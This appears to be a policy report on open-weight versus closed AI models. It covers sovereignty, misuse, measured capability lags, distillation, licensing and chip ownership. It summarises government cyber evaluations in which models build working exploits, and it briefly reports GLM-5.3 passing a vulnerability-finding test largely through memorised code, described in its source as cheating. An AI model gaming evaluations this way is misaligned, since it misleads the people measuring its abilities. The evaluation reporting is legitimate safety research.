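Both statements came more than a week before the order against Anthropic, which made the danger much easier to explain to voters. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that India's government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the order. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, still hoped for trusted cooperation with the United States. But he warned that further American limits would feed fears of a critical technology being "switched on and off" from outside (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

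Few advocates of national control want complete independence. Canada plans to build its key systems at home where possible, and otherwise to work with allies or buy commercial products. In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad (2026) consider full independence neither possible nor desirable, since even the United States relies on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking equipment. They define sovereignty as the ability to keep choosing, which a government could protect, for example, with contracts that guarantee continued access, let it move its data and tools elsewhere, and impose real penalties if the service disappears.

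Contracts would help most against a company. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad concede that being an important customer counts for less when a government acts on security grounds. The same problem applies to the proposal in *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) that India rely on the size of its market instead of trying to match the best American models. Yadav is probably right that no large AI company can ignore India, but the Commerce Department made the decision in June, and it didn't depend on sales to India.

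For a country that fears being cut off from foreign AI, how a model is released matters more than the developer's nationality. Mint argues that India needs tools that are trained on Indian data, run on Indian soil and cannot be disabled by a foreign directive, but does not need its own equivalent of Claude. An open-weight model from Beijing or Seattle, adapted with Indian data and installed in an Indian data centre, could meet all three conditions. The chips would still come from abroad. A foreign government could not easily disable the ones already installed, but it could prevent India from buying more.

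Critics object to the cost. Shah and Raman (2026), in *Govt's AI strategy problem*, dismiss a state-funded Indian language model as "just industrial policy". They point out that India's fighter jet, the Tejas, has an American engine, and that Indian software firms became world leaders using imported technology. American export controls date back at least to the late 1980s, when the United States blocked the sale to India of a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. In their view, neither this nor later controls held back India's growth. Most Indian firms don't need the latest models either. One of the two writers is building a service that analyses millions of court orders, and uses older and open-source models because they are cheaper.

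Training costs support their argument. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per unit to run, a national developer that sells 50 million units at home has an average cost of $22 per unit, against $3 for a foreign rival that sells a billion units worldwide. The sums under discussion in Europe are much larger than $1 billion. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets of €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and another €120 billion for semiconductors, most of which the Commission hopes to mobilise from other sources. Open source would get €2 billion over seven years, although downloading a model is the cheapest way to secure permanent access to it.

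But Shah and Raman save money by relying on others to keep publishing models, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight ones are Chinese. Shah and Raman's advice is sound for a firm that reads court orders, because it could keep using the models it already has if others stopped publishing new ones. A ministry that has to defend its networks against newer models might not be able to rely on its existing ones.

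Sovereignty programmes could also create new concentrations of power at home. The Government of Canada wants to support "Canadian champions", with the state as an anchor customer. If it bought most of its AI from one Canadian company, it would be less exposed to US government decisions, but it would depend on that company and might hesitate to regulate it strictly. The same policy would reduce concentration worldwide by adding another developer.

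Governments can use procurement to avoid some of this. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad say that governments should look for capability, resilience and bargaining power, and that buying European for its own sake is not enough. A state could also require the companies it funds to publish their weights, so that other hosts could run the models. This would make it harder for the champion to exploit its position, but also harder for it to recover its costs.

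### Capabilities too dangerous to spread

A government that publishes its national champion's model weights also makes them available to foreign criminals. People who put this danger first care most about what a model can do once anyone can have it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about openness in AI before large language models existed, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He defined openness broadly, to include scientific findings, code, data and a developer's goals. He thought its effects would be mostly good in the short and medium term, but he worried about a race in the long term. A developer far ahead of its competitors has time to slow down and make its system safe, but if openness lets the others catch up, it may lose its lead by slowing down. Bostrom accepted that openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He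 favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders help with safety work and scrutinise a developer's plans.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more concerned about terrorists and other rogue actors. They want governments to treat dangerous AI somewhat like the materials for weapons of mass destruction, by keeping track of advanced chips, protecting weights from theft and making sure that models have safeguards against misuse. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would make protecting them from theft pointless. It would also largely defeat the safeguards because, as Hedlin says, users can often remove them easily.

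In his post for Anthropic, Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders, the opposite of what the July letter's signatories had claimed. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending a population would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. But he wanted tests to establish how dangerous each model is, and would exempt weaker models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

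Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that limits can last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability keeps falling. A capability that only the richest laboratories can produce this year may be within reach of many smaller groups a few years later, whereas enriching uranium is still difficult eighty years after the first atomic bomb. A government determined to stop all these groups would need increasingly intrusive control over computers and the people who use them, and that control would itself concentrate power.

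She would instead use the delay between a capability's first appearance in an expensive frontier model and the point when it becomes cheap and widespread. The first appearance gives society a warning, and she calls the time that follows an adaptation buffer. During that time, software companies could repair the flaws that the new models find, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA could improve their checks on customers.

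The longer the buffer is relative to the time needed to prepare, the better this works. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin. A bank could repair many flaws in its software in that time, but it would be far too short for the kind of biological defence Amodei described. Toner's approach therefore looks much stronger against cyberattacks than against pandemics, although checks on DNA orders could begin before any dangerous model exists.

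Toner's argument about cost applies even in biology, and it suggests that limits on release would only postpone the problem. But a two-year delay would add two years to the buffer, so someone who agrees with her could support temporary limits on a few capabilities, provided that governments used the time to prepare.

Altman would put the limits elsewhere. In the October interview, he opposed licensing for models one or two generations behind the frontier, even if some bad things happened as a result. Khaama Press' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Justify Accepting Some Risks* reports that he accepted problems such as hacking and fraud in exchange for wide access, and considered control by a single laboratory an unacceptable trade-off. According to Huxiu, he did not accept catastrophic risks. But "behind the frontier" is a relative standard. If the best model of 2027 could help someone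 make a pandemic virus, it would be just as dangerous in 2029, when it might be two generations old and exempt. Amodei's tests avoid this problem because they apply to any sufficiently capable model, however old.

Limits also hinder the people studying the risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since outsiders can study and modify open-weight models much more freely than closed ones. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) claims that talk of "existential risk" serves to justify locking down the most advanced models. This may be true of some companies, but their motives don't determine whether a particular model can help someone make a virus.

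### The facts that divide the views

Some of these disagreements are about values. A French minister and an American general could agree on every fact and still want different countries to have the best models. But the views also depend on factual questions, of which seven matter most.

1. How far do open-weight models trail closed ones? Toner needs a lag long enough for society to prepare, while supporters of dispersal need one short enough for customers to leave a closed provider. The same lag might not serve both.
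2. What does it take to run a downloaded model, and who owns the computers? If a few American companies own most of them, a country could have the weights of every open model and still need American permission to use them on a large scale.
3. Who supplies open-weight models, and who uses them? Hedlin's fear of a Chinese ecosystem assumes that people build on the models they download. Shah and Raman's advice assumes that somebody will go on publishing them.
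4. How can governments and companies withdraw access? The sovereignty programmes are worth more if cut-offs like the one in June are likely to recur and a downloaded model would survive them.
5. Can developers in Europe, Canada, India and elsewhere make models that people would choose to use? If not, their governments may be paying for a backup that fails when they need it.
6. Do safety practices and legal duties differ by developer and country? Testing everywhere, as Amodei proposes, matters more if some developers now release dangerous models with little testing of their own.
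7. Do open weights protect against a seizure of political power? Activists could use them against a government that tried it, but so could the government against the activists.

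## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points in Raschka's comparison, but this doesn't show how many months Kimi trails. A bank needs the lag in months to work out how long it has to repair its software before anyone can download a model as strong as Fable. An Anthropic customer needs it to judge how many months of progress they would give up by switching to Kimi. Estimates for the models of 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten.

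### Turning scores into months

The simplest method takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51. The first closed model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months. It had been 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and was only 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

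This kind of lag measures how long a past gap took to close. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 scored 51, and nobody could know in June how long open-weight developers would need to reach 60.

The method needs a score that stays meaningful for years, which no single benchmark provides. A benchmark can't separate models once most of them get nearly everything right, and older models may score close to zero on a hard new benchmark. Few benchmarks have results for every model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

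The index builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which students answer different questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, uses a simple version in its own work:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of capability raises that chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

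Epoch applies the idea to whole benchmarks, and also estimates how steeply scores on each one rise with capability. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. Those two scores alone don't show which model is better. But if model C took both tests and scored 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one, then C is better than A, and B is better than C. With hundreds of models and dozens of tests, Epoch can use these overlaps to place every model on a single scale. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on it.

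### What researchers have measured

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 90% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so the two results are weak evidence that the gap has widened.

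For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which no closed model was significantly better. It then averaged the time since that day over the whole period. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is generous to open-weight models. If their scores had to be strictly higher, the average for 2026 would be six months.

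The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Suppose one closed model comes out in January and a clearly better one in April, and an open-weight model matches the January one in May. Subtracting the release dates of the two matching models gives a lag of four months. Epoch's method counts from April, when a clearly better model first existed, so the lag in May is one month, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

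*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, looks only at hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking all the way through takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

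Those comparisons provide little evidence on whether open-weight developers could match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) provided early evidence in July by jointly testing Kimi K3. On the hacking test "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models managed to run any code they chose in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

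Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that it was at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses a separate Epoch index, which measures only hacking ability.

CAISI compares American with Chinese models, but the best Chinese models it tested had open weights. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months between open-weight and closed models on a very different test, in which models answer questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

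| Measured by | Subject | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
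| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models by 2.2 months in yaroslavvb's count, five months on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight months on CAISI's tests. All three assessed the same model, so the differences come from the tests and how the gap was counted.

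Developers can train on public test questions or similar problems. V4 Pro was about two months behind closed models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI found a larger gap, using tests it chose before it knew the results, including some that developers could not have seen. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but these precautions make its estimate harder to dismiss.

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on an unpublished test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 42% and GPT-5.5 at 78%. An informal comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 also found that open models lagged further behind on private tests, by roughly eight to ten months, compared with four to six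 on public ones. However, some closed developers had partial access to the private tests, which could make the lags on those tests look longer than they are.

Models can also memorise answers unintentionally. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation shortens the measured lag only if it helps open-weight models more. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune harder for public tests, which would make the lag look shorter. The lag can also look longer than it is, because a host that runs an open-weight model badly makes it look weaker.

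The choice of tasks can change which model comes out ahead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. A week later, the British and American institutes found the same model far behind at writing attacks. Both results could be right, though the first is more useful to a web designer and the second to a bank's security team.

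Even a broad set of tests can miss what users value. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined tests of programming, research and office work into one score. They found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

All these estimates also leave out closed models that the public can't use. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, the public waited 114 days for Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag gives nearly eight months between what Anthropic's staff could use and what anyone could download. Open-weight developers also hold finished models back before releasing them, so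 the gap between the laboratories may be smaller.

### From months to capability

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how much models improve in four months. One common yardstick is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then:

capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, a four-month lag means a twofold difference in task length, and an eight-month lag means a fourfold difference. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the best open-weight model would complete 8-hour tasks with the shorter lag and 4-hour tasks with the longer one. With a doubling time of seven months, the differences would be only 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold.

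The formula assumes that progress is steady and that a lag measured on one set of tests also holds for task length. The second assumption may not hold, since in AISI's results GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long network attack than on the short tasks. The ratio also doesn't measure economic value. A model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth no more to someone who has only short tasks, but many times more to someone whose tasks are too long for the other model.

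If the lag stays constant, the ratio between closed and open-weight models stays the same but the difference grows. With a four-month doubling time and a four-month lag, the closed model's 16 hours would become 128 hours after a year, and the open-weight model's 8 hours would become 64. The difference would grow from 8 hours to 64, even though the lag was still four months.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so their odds differ by a factor of about 14. This implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, and about 43% of those it has a 5% chance of solving. The gap therefore matters most on tasks near the limit of what DeepSeek's model can do.

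### Distillation and the dispute over Moonshot

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. They later took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation. But they have data on only three generations, and the drop from 8.5 months to six is only about 30%. They also measure the time taken to match the first model of each generation, and closed laboratories have usually released better ones by then.

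One way to catch up is distillation, which works roughly like this:

1. A developer collects a large number of questions and tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model through that model's ordinary paid service and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own base model to produce the answers that remain.

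This saves the developer from paying experts to write solutions, or from running its own model repeatedly to find them. The developer still has to train a base model, which takes a great deal of compute. A model that only imitates another has no obvious way to surpass it, although further training on problems with checkable answers can let it do so on some tasks.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the Trump administration's accusation against Moonshot and named Anthropic's models as the source, according to The Decoder. If he meant Fable 5, the timing gives some support to Moonshot's denial and to the researchers who doubted the charge. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. It would have had more time to copy from older Claude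 models.

The Decoder saw Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation, presumably because Anthropic's public models refuse many hacking requests, so anyone copying them would get few useful answers about hacking. But the results could also be weak because Moonshot chose to train the model on little hacking material, as it says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that the model can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.ai had no ordinary way to collect its answers. Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5.3 on answers from other closed models. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't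 check this or tell how much of the catching-up is due to distillation.

If a large share of followers' progress comes from distillation, the gap may never close. Followers would always need a leader to copy, and the lag would settle at about the time it takes to collect the leader's answers and train on them. Amodei's claim that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but not past it is consistent with this, although he has an interest in stricter rules against distillation. Closed laboratories could also lengthen the lag by withholding their best models. If followers mostly rely on their own research, neither stricter rules nor withheld models would slow them much, and one of them could eventually take the lead.

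### When a lag matters

For everyday work, the lag often matters less than whether a model is good enough. A hospital that was satisfied with the best closed model last winter could switch to an open-weight model of the same quality by summer and keep using it. It might also save money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, at the developers' list prices. A closed provider has little power over such a customer, but much more over a software company that gives its models day-long programming jobs, because switching to a model eight months behind could mean doing a large part of that work by hand again.

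The lag gives cyber defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similarly capable models reached attackers. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen a user's files and passwords after the user simply opened a web page. Mozilla can respond by shipping repairs sooner after publishing them, which would help however far behind open-weight models are.

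Not every defender can move that fast. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A six-month lag is enough time to repair a browser many times, but a hospital with old equipment might need years.

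The lag could matter most if AI models come to do much of AI research, because the laboratory with the best model would then improve its next one faster than its rivals. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a four-month lag would mean a fourfold gap instead of a twofold one. Supporters of dispersal could still point to an unchanged lag in months, even though the leader's practical advantage had doubled. If the leader used its best model only for its own research, rivals could not copy the model's answers, and comparisons of public models would not show the growing gap.

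## What it takes to run a downloaded model, and who owns the computers

A hospital that is content with a model a few months behind the frontier can download Kimi K3 and stop paying for a closed service. It still needs a licence to use the model, a website to download it from, chips to run it on and a data centre to house the chips. In a year or two, it will probably want a better model too.

| What the user needs | Who can withdraw it | What could replace it |
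|---|---|---|
| A licence | The developer, as far as the licence allows | A model with a more permissive licence |
| The files | The website that distributes them | A saved copy, or another website |
| Chips | Chipmakers and governments that control exports, usually for new chips only | Another maker's chips, or older ones |
| A data centre | The host, if the user rents | Another host, or the user's own machines |
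| The next version | The developer | Another developer's model, or further training of the old one |

### The licence

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model without paying. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, as they do for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the $20 million revenue threshold includes their affiliates' revenue. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, so a very large hospital chain could run the model for its own staff without asking Moonshot. If the chain also used it to write to patients, it might have to display the name.

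The licence has no clause that lets Moonshot end it, but also none stating that it is irrevocable. Moonshot can more easily change the terms for its next model. Willison (2026) points out that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. Users can keep those easier terms only if they stay on K2.

Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3, according to Reuters' sources cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The companies had not reached an agreement when Channel Insider reported the talks.

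In the earlier invented example of a hundred competing hosts, each host had an average cost of $3 per million tokens. To keep $3 after paying Moonshot 30%, a host would have to charge about $4.29. If customers still bought a billion units of a million tokens each, Moonshot would collect about $1.29 billion, more than the $1 billion the imaginary model cost to train. Licence fees could therefore pay for open-weight models, but they would raise prices and give the developer back some control over the hosts.

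Governments could also forbid contracts with Chinese companies. Interconnected argues that American courts might treat downloading a model as an exempt transfer of information, whereas a contract with a Chinese company is plainly a business transaction.

### Nvidia and the download site

Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 through Hugging Face as a 1.56-terabyte download, which takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. The licence allows anyone with a copy to pass it on, so Hugging Face could not take the model away from people who have saved it. But the standard commands on Moonshot's page fetch the weights from Hugging Face automatically, and a company that relied on them without keeping a copy might be unable to set up a new server if the model disappeared from the site.

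On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $1 billion of this is shares meant to keep staff from leaving, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The deal needs regulators' approval, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

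The purchase would put the leading seller of AI chips in charge of a site with more than three million models and 18 million registered developers. A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to Lilly (2026) in *It's Official*. He had also called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reply that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Doing so would break neither promise. It would do little harm to a hospital that already has its copy of Kimi, but a rival chipmaker could find it harder to win customers.

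### The memory Kimi K3 needs

Chips calculate quickly only with numbers in their own memory, so a model's weights have to fit there:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's description of the model, which Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reproduces. Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits each, or half a byte, so the weights should take up about 1.4 TB, compared with 2.8 TB at 8 bits each. The file is a little larger than 1.4 TB because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, and because the 4-bit format adds a scaling number for every 32 parameters.

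A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, holds 1.13 TB, which is too little for Kimi K3. Two servers hold 2.26 TB, leaving about 0.7 TB for the text the model is working on. An 8-bit version would need three servers. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, also recommends two H200 servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes an easier option, a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight of AMD's newer MI355X chips, each with about twice as much memory as an H200. Moonshot itself recommends groups of 64 or more chips, so all these arrangements are close to the minimum.

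Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time. Almost every layer contains 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to stay in memory.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, is much easier to run than Kimi K3. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 27 GB and fit on one chip with room to spare. Kimi K3 has about 104 times as many parameters but does only about four times as much calculation per token, assuming the smaller model uses all its parameters for every token. A company therefore has to pay for a lot of memory to run Kimi K3 at all, but can then serve many people from the same copy, which favours a host with thousands of customers over a single hospital.

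### The cost of renting the chips

In July, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each. It charges $64 an hour for them, or about $561,000 a year. A single H100 at the same rate of $2 an hour could run the 27-billion-parameter model for about $17,500 a year.

Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output, so the $64 hourly rent for the 32 chips would buy about 4.3 million tokens there. If we ignore input, a hospital would save money by renting the chips only if they produced more than that every hour, day and night, which is about 1,200 tokens per second. A hospital whose staff mostly use the model during the day would probably pay extra for its independence.

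Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run Kimi K3 on their own infrastructure because of the cost. Most will use a host instead. They can still switch hosts if several have Moonshot's permission to offer the model and enough chips to run it.

### Equal weights and unequal power

Suppose each copy of Kimi K3 needs 16 chips, the number in two H200 servers. A university with 16 chips can run one copy, and a company with 100,000 chips can run 6,250. If a copy takes a day to check a program for security flaws, the company can check 6,250 programs in a day, which would take the university about 17 years.

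The calculation leaves out several things. One copy can work on many requests at once, so both of them would finish sooner. The company could also spread the model over larger groups of chips, as Moonshot recommends, and probably get more work out of each chip, which would widen the gap. But no company would give all its chips to one model, and some work, such as a single chain of reasoning, can't be divided among copies.

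The largest laboratories have far more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 32 H100s a copy, as in Hyperstack's test, OpenAI could have run about 54,000 copies of Kimi K3. The figure is rough because Epoch's unit measures calculating speed, not memory. Moonshot's licence would let OpenAI run these copies for its own research without asking, so releasing the weights also helps the companies that already have the most chips.

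### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, or the equivalent of 5 million H100s. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

These figures count each chip under its owner, regardless of where it is or who uses it, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Amodei predicted that open weights would shift power to those with the most chips, and he counted the frontier laboratories among them. That describes who uses the chips more closely than who owns them. His company, Anthropic, runs its models partly on chips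 that belong to Google, which sells a competing model.

Epoch's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world's total. The rest does other work, such as choosing advertisements and serving other cloud customers.

All of the five big owners except Meta run large cloud businesses, and they compete with CoreWeave and smaller companies such as Hyperstack. With that many suppliers, none should be able to dictate prices for long. But demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and in a shortage every supplier may prefer a customer who wants 100,000 chips to one who wants 32. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the shortage could ease unless demand grows just as fast.

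A customer who moves from Amazon to Microsoft still depends on a company under American law. Ownership is therefore more concentrated by country than by company, though estimates by country vary with what they count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only the large clusters in its dataset. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up.

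| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Compute by the owner's nationality, end of 2025 | Over 70% for the five largest companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

China's share is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from how much compute Chinese companies need and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what Epoch's ownership share implies. Chips rented abroad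 may account for part of the difference.

By location, Epoch's figures put about 18% in all other countries combined. American companies own some of that share, because they often build data centres abroad. A government that wants to use Kimi K3 without depending on the United States may therefore find that the nearest data centre belongs to an American company such as Microsoft.

### Who makes the chips

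A state that builds its own data centre still has to buy chips, probably from Nvidia. According to The Indian Express, Nvidia has more than half of the market for GPUs, the type of chip most widely used for AI. That figure excludes TPUs, the chips Google designs. Google's TPUs were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

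Kimi K3 also runs on AMD's chips, so its users don't have to use Nvidia's. But Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which all design AI chips, are American companies. Buyers can make them compete on price, but can't avoid American export controls by switching from one to another.

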